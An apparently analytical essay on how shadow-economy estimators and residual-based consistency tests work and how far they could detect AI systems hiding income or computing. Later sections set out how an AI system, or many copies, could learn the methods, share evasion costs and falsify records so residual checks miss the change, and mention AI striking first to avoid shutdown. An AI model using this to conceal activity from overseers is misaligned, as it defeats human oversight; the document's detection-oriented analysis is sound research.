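# Detecting hidden AI economic activity when the hidden party knows the method

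## How is unreported economic activity measured, and what do the methods assume?

The shadow economy is the part of a country's production that people hide from the authorities. For example, a builder might take cash without writing an invoice, or a restaurant might pay half its wages in unrecorded cash. Officials can't count this work directly, so since the 1950s economists have estimated it from by-products such as banknotes in circulation, electricity use, and mismatches between a country's recorded income and its spending. Each of these by-products is a *trace*. An *estimator* is a rule for using observed data to estimate an unobserved quantity, and the *hidden actor* is the person, firm or AI system whose activity goes unreported.

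Economists designed these estimators for businesses such as builders and restaurants, whose owners generally don't study the methods. An AI system that earns or computes more than it reports could have read all the published research on them, and so could a person using an AI system to hide income or computation. How much this matters depends on what economists assume when they use the methods, and they assume a great deal even when the people being measured don't know the methods.

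### Concealed or merely unrecorded

*Estimating the Size of the Shadow Economy* (Schneider and Buehn, 2016) defines the shadow economy as legal market production that people deliberately conceal to avoid taxes or social security contributions, labour standards such as the minimum wage, or paperwork. The word "deliberately" matters because plenty of output is missing from official figures without anybody hiding it, for example when a farmer eats his own maize or a statistical office works from an old list of firms.

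National accountants divide unobserved activity into five categories, which Schneider (2021) lists in *Do Different Estimation Methods Lead to Implausible Differences*: legal production that people conceal, illegal production, small-scale informal production, goods that households make for themselves, and activity that the statistical office should have recorded but missed. The mix varies widely between countries. In 2011–12 Italy's statisticians estimated unobserved activity at 17.5% of GDP, of which 16.2 points was concealed. Austria's figure was 7.5%, with 3.5 points from gaps in the statistics and 2.4 from concealment. In Mexico, informal production made up about two thirds of a 15.9% total.

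Only the concealed part matters when the hidden party knows the method, since the maize farmer will not change his behaviour in response to an estimator. The popular national estimators combine most of these categories, and some add others. Schneider broke down one set of German estimates averaging 16.2% of GDP and found that 5.8 points consisted of legally bought materials, smuggling and similar crime, do-it-yourself work and help from neighbours. He labels the breakdown "rough estimates", then uses the proportion left after such deductions in Germany and Estonia, about 65%, to scale down the figures for 31 European countries.

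### Excess cash

The currency-demand method assumes that hidden trade is paid for in cash, because bank transfers leave a record. If hidden trade grows, people should hold more cash than they need for legal business.

Peter Gutmann's 1977 version uses only arithmetic. *Mission Implausible III* (Hanousek and Palda, 2004) explains it in order to criticize it. The economist picks a year in which nobody is assumed to have hidden anything and notes the ratio of cash to bank deposits, say 25 to 100. This ratio gives the *baseline*, what the data would look like if nothing were hidden. Suppose that some years later deposits are still 100 but cash has risen to 35. At the baseline ratio, cash would be 25, so the *residual*, the gap between the observed amount and the baseline, is 10. Gutmann attributed all of it to hidden trade. If a unit of money supports the same amount of economic activity in both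 economies, then 10 units of hidden money against 125 of legal money (25 in cash, 100 in deposits) make the hidden economy 8% of the size of the official one.

Vito Tanzi replaced the fixed ratio with a regression in the early 1980s:

$$\ln(C/M_2) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(1+TW) + \beta_2 \ln(WS/Y) + \beta_3 \ln R + \beta_4 \ln(Y/N) + u$$

The left side of the equation is cash relative to bank deposits. The right side contains the average tax rate $TW$, the share of wages in national income (wage earners used to get paid in cash), the interest rate on savings, income per head, and an error term $u$. Tanzi fitted the equation to American data for 1929–1980. To estimate the size of the shadow economy, the economist uses the equation to predict the amount of cash at today's taxes, then again with taxes at their lowest level. The economist treats the difference as hidden cash and multiplies it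 by the velocity of money, the number of times a unit of money changes hands in a year.

Tanzi's excess is the difference between two predictions, so it excludes the error term, $u$. If hidden trade doubled for reasons unrelated to tax, the extra cash would appear mostly in $u$, and the estimate would miss that part.

The newest worldwide figures come from this family. *Shadow economy exposed* (2025), by economists at the accounting and consulting firm EY, covers 131 countries up to 2023. They modelled the share of cash in the money supply using data from 101 countries, with an averaging technique to choose among hundreds of thousands of combinations of explanatory variables. They then estimated how much less cash each country would hold if it had the best values in the sample for tax rates, unemployment, government effectiveness, integrity of the legal system and the number of people working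 unpaid in family businesses. From this they estimated the 2023 shadow economy at 11.8% of world GDP, or 19.3% if every country counts equally, because shadow economies are larger relative to GDP in poor countries. The shadow economy had shrunk since 2000 in 119 of the 131 countries.

EY's benchmark improves on assuming a base year with no shadow economy. But EY, like Tanzi, still assumes that money circulates at the same velocity in the hidden economy as elsewhere, and concedes that this is very difficult, if not impossible, to check. Schneider and Buehn also object that foreigners hold many dollar bills unrelated to the American shadow economy, and that not all hidden trade uses cash. A Norwegian survey for 1980 estimated that roughly 80% of it did.

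### Electricity

Nearly all production uses electricity, and across many countries electricity consumption and GDP have grown at about the same rate. In 1996, Daniel Kaufmann and Aleksander Kaliberda used this pattern to estimate hidden output. Their method uses growth in electricity consumption as a proxy for growth in the whole economy, including the hidden part, then subtracts official output from the estimated total.

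Their figures for Ukraine, which Hanousek and Palda reproduce, show how the calculation works. Earlier research on the Soviet economy suggested a hidden share of about 12% in 1989, so overall output starts at 100 and official output at 88.8. After that, overall output follows the electricity figures. The last two rows are calculated by subtraction and division.

| | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 |
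|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in electricity use | – | 0.0% | −2.2% | −6.2% | −7.8% | −11.7% |
| Overall output | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 91.7 | 84.6 | 74.7 |
| Official output | 88.8 | 84.5 | 73.2 | 60.4 | 51.4 | 38.8 |
| Hidden output | 11.2 | 15.5 | 24.6 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 35.9 |
| Hidden share of overall output | 11% | 16% | 25% | 34% | 39% | 48% |

Ukraine's official output fell by more than half while its power use fell by a quarter, and the method counts the whole gap as hidden production. By this estimate, nearly half the economy was underground by 1994.

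The figure assumes that a 1% fall in output lowers electricity use by 1%. In a slump, a 1% fall in output might lower electricity use by only 0.5%, because lights, heating and half-idle plant keep running. The same electricity readings would then imply that overall output fell to about 54 and that the hidden share in 1994 was 28%. An economist cannot determine from the electricity data which value to use.

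Hanousek and Palda think the relationship between electricity use and economic activity was too unstable in the formerly communist countries to measure the shadow economy. Czech iron and steel output fell from 21 million tons to six million between 1990 and 1997, which cut power use for reasons unrelated to tax evasion, while Czech households replaced coal stoves with gas and electric heating. Their best evidence comes from comparing yearly changes in published electricity-based estimates for the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia with changes in winter temperature. A winter one degree colder went with an estimated shadow economy larger by about 1.5% of GDP. The sample has only 26 observations, but home heating explains this pattern much better than tax evasion does.

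### Causes and indicators

The third family goes by the name MIMIC, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". Here the economist treats the shadow economy as a latent variable, something that no instrument records but that has measurable things on either side of it. On one side are causes, such as taxes, regulation and unemployment. On the other are indicators that ought to move when the shadow economy moves, such as cash holdings, the official employment rate and average working time. With $\eta$ for the size of the shadow economy, $x$ for the causes and $y$ for the indicators, the model is

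$$\eta = \gamma' x + \zeta, \qquad y = \lambda \eta + \varepsilon$$

where $\zeta$ and $\varepsilon$ are random errors. Since nobody observes $\eta$, ordinary regression is no use. The economist works out how the causes and indicators should vary together if the model were true, compares that with how they do vary together, and picks the coefficients that bring the two closest.

The MIMIC method produces an index with no unit, which can show a rise of a tenth from one year to the next but not the size of the unreported economy. To convert the index to a percentage of GDP, researchers calibrate it, usually with a few values from a currency-demand study. Schneider and Buehn remark that MIMIC and currency-demand results for Germany are close, and add in a footnote that the calibration makes this unsurprising. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for either method.

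An estimate can also depend largely on the causes of unreported activity. In *Shadow economy to continue slight upward trend in 2026*, the German research institute IAW and Schneider calculated their forecast from expected GDP growth of 1.2%, 2.9 million unemployed and inflation of 2.0%, so nothing a hidden actor did in 2026 could have affected it.

MIMIC has drawn the harshest criticism of the three methods. In *Estimating the Underground Economy using MIMIC Models*, Breusch (2005) examined three published applications, found the method "subjective and pliable in practice", and judged it "unfit for the purpose". Dell'Anno and Schneider, whose work was among those examined, defended it in a reply, *Estimating the underground economy by using MIMIC models*. A decade later, Feige (2016), in *Reflections on the Meaning and Measurement of Unobserved Economies*, questioned both what Schneider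 means by "shadow economy" and whether his figures are sound. Schneider replied in *Comment on Feige's Paper "Reflections on the Meaning and Measurement"* that he had documented his data properly and that the same criticism applied to Feige's own results. He had a point about Feige's results, though that doesn't make his own figures sound. Feige's transactions method, which compares the total volume of payments with official output, put the German shadow economy at around 30% of GDP in the early 1980s, a level that Schneider and Buehn dismiss as unrealistic.

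### How far apart the answers lie

Schneider and Buehn collect estimates of Germany's shadow economy in 1980 that range from 8.2% to 34.0% of GDP. Economists using the same method also disagree. Using currency demand, Gebhard Kirchgässner estimated that the shadow economy's share of GDP more than tripled, from 3.1% in 1970 to 10.3% in 1980, while Langfeldt estimated that it barely changed, from 12.1% to 12.6%.

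The most widely cited worldwide figures before EY's came from *Shadow Economies Around the World*, a 2018 International Monetary Fund paper by Leandro Medina and Friedrich Schneider. They used a MIMIC model to cover 158 countries from 1991 to 2015 and found an average shadow economy of 31.9% of GDP, ranging from 7.2% in Switzerland to 62.3% in Bolivia. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. EY's figures imply about 35% for Bolivia in 2000 and 32% in 2023, far below the 2018 paper's figure. More recent MIMIC estimates are also higher than EY's. *A Review of the Driving Forces of the Informal Economy* (Asllani and Schneider, 2024) puts the European Union at 17.3% in 2022, down from 22.6% in 2003, while EY's figure for most of western Europe in 2023 is between 5% and 8%.

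The table compares estimates from three approaches for roughly the same date, as percentages of GDP. The first two columns come from Schneider's 2021 comparison, and the third is derived from EY's country results.

| Country | National accounts, 2011–12 | MIMIC, 2011–12 | EY, currency demand, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Norway | 1.0 | 14.5 | 7.1 |
| Canada | 2.2 | 11.7 | 4.8 |
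| Belgium | 4.6 | 17.0 | 8.0 |
| Poland | 15.4 | 24.7 | 13.4 |
| Italy | 17.5 | 21.4 | 9.6 |

MIMIC's estimate for Austria looks close to the national accounts figure, but the estimates for the other countries in the column don't match as well. A constant correction wouldn't fix the difference, because MIMIC gives higher figures than the national accounts in all six countries here but lower ones in seven of the eight Sub-Saharan African countries that Schneider examined.

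Surveys give yet another set of estimates. The Stockholm School of Economics in Riga surveys company managers in the Baltic states every year. *Latvia's shadow economy remains high*, which it published in June 2026, put the shadow economy in 2025 at 21.8% of GDP in Latvia, 20.8% in Estonia and 23.6% in Lithuania. EY's estimates for 2023 were 9.3%, 7.4% and 7.4%, in the same order, and two years of change cannot explain a gap that large.

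*Measuring the unobservable*, a 2022 paper that itself belongs to the MIMIC tradition, calls the statistical offices' figures the best source on the size of the shadow economy, because those offices can see confidential records that outside researchers can't. That seems right, though practice differs from office to office, and Norway's 1% may depend as much on its statisticians' methods as on how much its builders leave unreported. The national methods are probably reliable enough to tell a country with a large shadow economy from one with a small one, but not to make finer distinctions.

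### The trace must not respond

Cold winters, steelworks closures and dollars held abroad all distort estimates of unreported activity, even when no one is trying to evade them. Critics of the national methods spend much less time on errors that hidden actors cause deliberately.

*Evidence of the Invisible* (Slemrod and Weber, 2012) reviews how economists use indirect evidence to study tax evasion, and calls for more credible research designs. For a trace to support an inference about hidden activity, it must move with the true activity and must not change when people try to hide that activity. For example, if a shopkeeper understates his income but buys as much food as ever, his grocery spending will look too high for the income he reports. But if he starts paying for groceries with unrecorded cash, an estimate based on recorded purchases will wrongly indicate that he reported his income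 honestly.

In Schneider and Buehn's theoretical model of why people join the shadow economy, the chance of getting caught depends on both enforcement and what people do to avoid detection. But their measurement equation, $y = \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$, includes terms for hidden activity and random error but no term for efforts to avoid detection.

Putting one in shows what it does. Let $c$ be the amount by which hidden actors manage to reduce the trace:

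$$y = \lambda \eta - c + \varepsilon$$

An economist who leaves out the concealment term $c$ and estimates hidden activity as $y/\lambda$ will underestimate it by $c/\lambda$ on average. Collecting more observations averages away the random error $\varepsilon$ but doesn't remove this bias, because concealment always lowers the estimate. Concealment can also distort the estimated trend. If hidden activity doubles while hidden actors learn to suppress half of the trace, the estimate doesn't change.

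Hidden trade leaves a trace in cash only because people conceal it. They moved the trade into banknotes to keep it out of bank records, and economists then used the banknotes to detect it. The method works as long as hidden actors respond to the tax inspector and ignore the economist. For most of them that has been a safe assumption, since a plumber who takes cash has no reason to care about the national ratio of cash to deposits.

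Hanousek and Palda mention one episode in which the trace may have moved. In 1995 Slovakia introduced cash registers that the state could monitor, and they describe a temporary drop in the use of cash while people in the informal economy adapted. Their own data are less dramatic. The Slovak ratio of cash to demand deposits still rose that year, from 29.6% to 30.5%, but the Czech ratio, which usually moved alongside it, jumped from 27.2% to 33.5%. That fits their story without proving it. If they are right, anyone using currency demand in 1995 would have underestimated Slovak evasion just as the state was taking an interest in it. (How people behave once they know that someone is measuring them is a large subject of its own.)

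### Why the question arises for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should be able to own things, more for the sake of human safety than fairness to machines. They begin by noting that humans can switch off or retrain an AI system whose goals differ from their own. A capable system that foresees this has a reason to attack first, and humans who foresee that attack have a reason to act even sooner. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better in peace.

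Salib and Goldstein argue that law can change the payoffs of conflict between AI systems and humans. If AI systems are allowed to hold property, make contracts and sue for damage, they and humans can trade, and both would lose future gains by fighting. In their view, rights that only protect a system's welfare would not have this effect, because they don't enable trade.

One worry is that a system that works day and night and can run many copies of itself might save its way to an enormous share of a country's wealth, which buys more computing and political influence. Another is that trade keeps the peace only while the gains from trade are worth more than the gains from taking. Even a trader who is better at everything profits from specialising and buying the rest, but that profit can be arbitrarily small.

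A legislature that accepted the argument might still want to cap what AI systems can own or how much computing they can control, or at least require reporting, while one that rejected it would want a cap of zero. Either way, someone has to detect breaches, and there is currently little data to help. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published estimate of concealed economic activity by AI systems. Analysts have estimated how many AI chips smugglers have moved past export controls, but those estimates don't cover AI systems' earnings or trade.

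The shadow-economy estimators would be poor tools for detecting hidden AI activity. An AI system doesn't need banknotes, so its hidden trade would not add to the demand for currency. The usual MIMIC indicators include the employment rate and average working time, which fall when people move into undeclared jobs, but an AI system has no declared job to leave. Electricity use is more promising because computing needs power, but national figures vary with the winter weather and are far too coarse to reveal one system.

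National estimates are also poorly suited to enforcing a limit on AI wealth or computing. Hanousek and Palda complain that these estimates don't identify who is evading, and enforcement requires a test that flags a particular account, firm or building. That test can go wrong in two ways, which the example of a bakery shows.

Suppose a bakery's declared baking uses an average of 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, which is the baseline. Daily use is normally distributed around the baseline, with a standard deviation of 5 kilowatt-hours. This variation sets the *noise floor*, the size below which a single observation cannot reveal hidden activity. An inspector reads the meter for one day and raises the alarm if it shows more than 110 kilowatt-hours.

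An honest bakery's reading will exceed 110 on about 2.3% of days. This is the *false-alarm probability*, the chance of an alarm when nothing is hidden. If the baker runs an undeclared batch that takes 15 kilowatt-hours, average use rises to 115 and the reading exceeds 110 on about 84% of days. This is the *detection probability*, the chance of an alarm when something is hidden. For an undeclared batch of 2 kilowatt-hours, well under the noise floor, the detection probability is 5.5%, only about 3 percentage points above the false-alarm probability.

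If the inspector lowers the limit to 105, the probability of detecting the larger batch rises to about 98%, but the probability of a false alarm rises to 16%. Among 1,000 honest bakeries, a single day's readings would then lead to roughly 160 false accusations instead of 23.

These calculations assume that the baker does nothing to hide the undeclared batch from the electricity meter. If he bakes it in a gas oven, his electricity readings have the same distribution as an honest baker's. The probability of detection at the 110 limit then drops from 84% to 2.3%, and wherever the inspector sets the limit, the test will flag him exactly as often as it flags an honest baker.

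## Do people change their behaviour once they know the measure?

A baker who moves his undeclared batch to a gas oven to avoid detection must first know that the inspector reads the electricity meter. Since the 1970s, economists have had two standard warnings about this kind of response: the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law. The two are different claims, though people often treat them as one idea.

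### Two warnings

In 1976, Robert Lucas published a critique of the statistical models that governments used to predict the effects of new policies. These models consist of relations fitted to past data, such as the relation between households' income and their spending. Those relations reflect decisions that people made while expecting the policies of the day. Suppose a government has only ever given temporary tax rebates, and households saved most of the money. A model fitted to those years will predict that a permanent tax cut also raises spending very little. The prediction will probably be wrong, because people who expect the money every year will spend more of it. Lucas argued that a relation that fits well under the old policy may not hold under a new one, because people's decisions depend on the policy.

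Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, proposed his law in 1975 while writing about attempts to control the money supply. He argued that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It is stronger than the original because it leaves out "tends to".

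Both warnings apply only if somebody acts on the measure, because otherwise people who know about it have no reason to respond. If the tax office began choosing towns for audit by their excess cash, the policy would have changed and Lucas's argument would apply. Whether the ratio of cash to deposits then became useless would depend on what traders could gain by altering it and what that would cost them. Neither warning includes an estimate of how large the effect would be. Estimating that requires cases where a method became known and somebody tracked what happened next.

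### A published word list

Investment funds use software to read company reports, and a simple way to score a report's tone is to count its negative words. Researchers used to take those words from a Harvard psychological dictionary of general English. It worked badly in finance because it counted words like "liability", an ordinary accounting term, as negative. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for financial reports, which became the standard.

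Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, used that publication to test whether companies write for the software. They examined 324,607 annual and quarterly reports by American companies from 2004 to 2016. They used the regulator's server logs to work out how often machines had downloaded each company's earlier reports, treating any address that fetched the reports of more than 50 companies in a day as a machine. If companies were adapting to software, those with many machine readers should have cut back on words from the new list after 2011, but not on words from the Harvard list. The comparison with the Harvard list matters because simply having better news to report should have lowered both counts.

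After 2011, companies with machine downloads one standard deviation higher used 9 to 11 fewer of the new list's negative words per 10,000 words, beyond any earlier difference. The average report had about 163 per 10,000. Use of Harvard's negative words did not fall in the same way, and before 2011 the trends were similar for the most and least machine-read companies. Among words that only the new list counts as negative, those that companies dropped most included "restatement", "declined" and "misstatement".

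The design has weaknesses. Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009, so 2011 is not a sharp starting date, and large, heavily traded companies attract more machine readers than other companies do. The effect is modest, about 0.15 standard deviations. An investor who kept counting words would have judged the most machine-read companies slightly too favourably, but the count would still have been informative.

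The published version, by Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), adds a second event, the 2018 release of Google's language model BERT. It also reports that the effect was stronger in companies that needed outside finance and in those less likely to be sued. The second finding makes sense, since dropping a negative word has no penalty unless a shareholder later sues over it.

### A published formula

Officials in Colombia had more to gain. From 1994, municipalities interviewed households about their housing, schooling, earnings and possessions, and a formula turned the answers into a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

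Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. The number of families at each poverty score should change smoothly around the eligibility cutoff of 47, because poverty itself doesn't jump there. For each year, they estimated the size of any jump in the number of families at the cutoff, where zero means no jump.

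| 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.55 |

None of the jumps up to 1997 is statistically distinguishable from zero, but all the later ones are. Poverty from Colombia's 1999 recession can't explain the pattern, because Camacho and Conover found no jump in 1993, 1997 or 2003 when they calculated the same score from household surveys in which no benefit depended on the answers. They roughly estimate that three million people ended up with altered scores, at a cost of 7% of the health and social security budget.

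This was possible because the officials who learned the formula could also change what went into it, since the municipalities processed the interviews themselves. Elections gave them a motive. In the six months before mayoral elections, the jump was larger where the previous race had been close.

The cheating left traces in the recorded answers. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from those answers, most matched the recorded scores, so the cheats had generally changed the answers rather than just typing in a lower score. But many of them seem to have reused one set of answers that worked. About 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers to others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them fell below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods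 on a single day, and all of them had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions.

The government replaced the census in 2003 with one that had new questions and a secret formula. Secrecy evidently didn't end the manipulation, since Camacho and Conover cite a study documenting that individuals manipulated the new census too.

Changing an answer on a form takes almost no effort. In an experiment in Indonesia, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues had the government add a question about flat-screen televisions to its poverty census in randomly chosen provinces. In a later survey, people in those provinces reported 16% fewer such televisions, according to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). But Banerjee's team found no change in television sales, so people were lying about their televisions to look poor, but apparently not going without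 them.

### What it costs to move a measure

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), by the same three economists, reports the clearest measurements of that cost, from a field experiment in Kenya. Lenders there decide on small loans based on how applicants use their phones, and borrowers try to work out what the lenders reward. The economists built an app that recorded phone use in a similar way and recruited 1,557 people in and around Nairobi.

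Their model of gaming is simple. Suppose a scoring rule pays $b$ for each unit of some behaviour, such as a text message sent. A person who would naturally do $x_0$ units can do $x$ instead, but the change costs effort worth $\tfrac{1}{2}k(x-x_0)^2$, where a larger $k$ means that the behaviour is harder to change. It pays to continue until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when $k(x-x_0)=b$. So

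$$x = x_0 + \frac{b}{k}$$

A relation fitted to people's natural behaviour holds when the rule gives them no reward for changing it. When the rule does reward a change, they shift their behaviour by $b/k$, which is a simple case of Lucas's argument. The same reasoning gives the size of the concealment term $c$ in the shadow-economy equation $y = \lambda\eta - c + \varepsilon$. A hidden actor who loses $b$ for every unit of trace will suppress $b/k$ units of it.

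If everyone had the same $k$, the measurer could subtract the shift and lose nothing. Scores become inaccurate when $k$ differs between people. Suppose a rule pays 2 per unit, half the population has $k=4$ and the other half has $k=0.4$. The first half shifts by 0.5 and the second by 5. A measurer who can't tell them apart can subtract the average shift of 2.75, but every score will still be wrong by 2.25, too low for the first half and too high for the second. In the Kenyan data, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th.

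To estimate how hard each behaviour was to change, Björkegren and colleagues paid participants to change one randomly chosen behaviour at a time, for example by paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Incoming messages and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, because they depend on somebody else. Complicated statistics, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple totals.

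In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, for using their phones like a certain type of person, such as a high earner. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to predict. Others also saw the exact formula and had a calculator that showed how much each change in behaviour would earn them.

A standard formula, fitted to natural behaviour, had a typical payment error of $3.78 when participants didn't know the formula and $4.64 when they did, an increase of 23%. The economists also tested a formula that put less weight on behaviour that was easy to fake. Its typical error when participants knew the formula was $4.13, or 9.3% above $3.78.

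Participants who didn't know the formula were bad at gaming it. 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the formula penalised. Among those who saw the formula, 75% of the changes went in the direction it rewarded. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, but the difference between the groups is large.

Refitting the formula each time people adapt to it does not always produce a stable formula. Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated refitting in a case they chose because manipulation does a lot of damage there. Each new formula fitted the latest data well, then failed when people responded to it. The formulas alternated between relying heavily on the most easily changed behaviour and almost ignoring it, and never settled. In other cases they do settle, but a good fit to past data does not show that they have.

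The more robust formula avoids this cycle, but the economists could build it only because paid volunteers had shown them how they would cheat. A hidden actor won't volunteer that information. Guesswork is a limited substitute, because when the economists asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments, the costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. The experiment also involved small stakes and a formula that predicted people's characteristics poorly, so the 23% doesn't show what would happen to a better measure when much more money is at stake.

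### Evasion that random audits miss

In Colombia and Kenya, the researchers could check the manipulated data against more reliable data, such as a survey whose answers had no consequences for the respondents. Tax authorities use random audits for the same purpose. The US Internal Revenue Service picks some tax returns at random and has examiners go through them in detail. A taxpayer can't avoid selection by filing a return that looks normal, but the examiner still has to find any hidden income.

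*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) combined random audits with data from other enforcement, including a crackdown on undeclared foreign accounts. It found that random audits miss most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits are taxed on their owners' returns. Both are concentrated among the rich. After correcting for this, the paper estimated that unreported income rises from 7% of true income in the bottom half of the population to more than 20% in the top 1%. Sophisticated evasion that the audits missed accounts for 6 percentage points of the figure for the top 1%.

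Their explanation is that the lawyers, shell companies and foreign banks needed for good concealment have a fixed cost. People with a lot to hide can afford it, and the rich have an extra reason to pay because they face more audits. So examiners are least likely to find evasion by the taxpayers with the most to hide, and auditing more returns in the same way won't correct the estimate.

Gerald Auten and David Splinter, economists at the US Treasury and at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, think this correction attributes too much evasion to the top. In their own estimates of American inequality, they distribute unreported income according to audit findings, which gives the top 1% a smaller share of it. The share of evasion attributed to the top also depends on whether one ranks people by reported or true income, because someone who reports little and hides a large income ranks high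 only by true income.

Neither side can observe income that nobody found, so the 6 points depend on assumptions about how much remains hidden. The direction of the error seems much more certain than its size, because people did own foreign accounts that auditors had missed, and they disclosed many of them only when the government took action against the banks.

### What carries over to AI systems

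All of these studies observed people, and an AI system would differ from people in ways that mostly help the hidden actor. Language models have very likely been trained on the textbooks and freely available papers that describe the estimators. An AI system could also adapt quickly. Colombian officials got their formula in the second half of 1997 and had manipulated the scores by 1998, whereas a program could adjust its behaviour as soon as it had worked out a response.

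Copying matters more, because copies can share the cost of working out how to hide income. Suppose it costs $100,000 to find a way to hide a certain kind of income from an examiner. Nobody would pay that to hide $5,000, but if a thousand copies of one AI system each had $5,000 to hide, the cost would be $100 each. Sophisticated evasion would then be worthwhile even for actors with little to hide.

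Many copies could also learn an unpublished rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, deduced its rules, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. He could deduce the rules because the lender answered every application. A hidden actor has much less to learn from an estimator if nobody acts visibly on its results until an inspection.

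A system that knows a method may still be unable to defeat it. A textbook gives the general form of an estimator, but usually not the numbers that a particular agency has fitted or the threshold at which it investigates. An AI system that has read the textbook is therefore closer to the Kenyans who knew only what the app was trying to predict than to those who had the formula and a calculator. It would still have to guess, though it would probably guess better than they did.

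Some traces are also hard to change, however well the hidden actor understands them. The Kenyans knew exactly what they would earn for an incoming call, but they needed somebody else to make it. An AI system needs just as much power for its computing whether or not it knows that an inspector reads the electricity meter.

Copies that use the same trick are likely to leave the same pattern, as the 45,000 Colombians with a score of 31 did, so an investigator who recognises the pattern in one copy can search for the others. The officials responsible for those scores had the formula and controlled the data, but economists could still detect the manipulation by counting how many families fell on each side of 47 instead of examining individual scores. To pass that test too, the officials would have had to make both the overall distribution of scores and the answers behind each score look like those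 of an honest town.

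## Can a hidden actor make the residual look normal?

An inspector who holds several records of the same business, such as cash takings, tax filings and electricity meter readings, can check whether they imply about the same level of activity, and investigate if one is far from the others. A hidden actor who knows this will try to falsify the records so that they still agree. Engineers who run power grids face the same problem with false meter readings, and they have worked out exactly when false readings can be made to agree.

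### How the test works

Suppose the inspector has $m$ readings, written as a list $z$, and wants to know $n$ unknown quantities, written as a list $x$. The standard model is

$$z = Hx + e$$

where $H$ is a table of numbers showing how much each reading rises when each unknown rises by one unit, and $e$ is random error. The inspector picks the estimate $\hat{x}$ that brings $H\hat{x}$ as close as possible to the readings. What remains, $z - H\hat{x}$, is the list of residuals. The inspector squares them, adds them up and raises the alarm if the total exceeds a limit.

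If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total for honest readings, divided by $\sigma^2$, follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom. The inspector can therefore set the limit to give the desired false-alarm probability.

Suppose a shop's monthly activity, in thousands of dollars, is unknown. Cash, tax filings and electricity each give a reading of it, converted to the same unit, with a standard deviation of 5. Since all three measure the same thing, the best fit is their average. For a false-alarm probability of 5%, the limit on the sum of the squared residuals is about 150.

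| | Cash | Tax filings | Electricity | Average | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 103 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 14 |
| All three lowered by 30 | 73 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 14 |
| Only cash and tax filings lowered by 30 | 73 | 68 | 99 | 80 | 554 |

### A change that leaves no residual

In the second row the shopkeeper has hidden 30% of the activity, but the sum of squares is the same as before. Lowering every reading by $c$ also lowers the average by $c$, so each reading's distance from the average doesn't change.

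Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general version. Suppose a hidden actor adds a list of changes to the readings, and that list equals $Hc$ for some $c$. The best fit then moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x}+c$, and the residuals are

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which are the residuals of the honest readings. The estimate is wrong by $c$, which can be any size, and the alarm sounds exactly as often as it would have done anyway.

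A cleverer formula for the residual doesn't help either, as Xiao and Weng (2026) show in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*. They treat the readings as a point in space and the residual as the distance from that point to the set of mutually consistent readings. For the shop, that set is the line on which all three readings are equal. Lowering all three by the same amount moves the point parallel to the line, so the distance stays the same and any test based only on this distance misses the change, however the hidden actor produced the false readings.

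Falsifying the readings this way still has two requirements, which Liu and colleagues set out for power grids. The hidden actor must know $H$, which here means knowing which records the inspector compares and how each one responds to activity. It must also be able to alter the readings. If it controls more than $m-n$ of them, it can always make some change of the form $Hc$. For the shop, $m-n$ is 2, so the shopkeeper must control all three readings. For an AI system, knowing $H$ is probably the easier requirement, since it could estimate much of $H$ from published data on ordinary businesses, whereas meters and bank ledgers belong to other people.

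### When one reading is out of reach

Suppose the electricity figure comes from a sealed meter that the shopkeeper can't alter. It is then a *protected measurement*. The shopkeeper can still lower cash and tax filings by $c$, but the average falls by only $2c/3$. Electricity ends up $2c/3$ higher relative to the average than before, while cash and tax filings each end up $c/3$ lower. The squares of these changes add up to

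$$\left(\tfrac{2c}{3}\right)^2 + \left(-\tfrac{c}{3}\right)^2 + \left(-\tfrac{c}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{2c^2}{3}$$

With $c = 30$ this is 600. The third row of the table shows 554 because the changes partly cancel the existing random errors.

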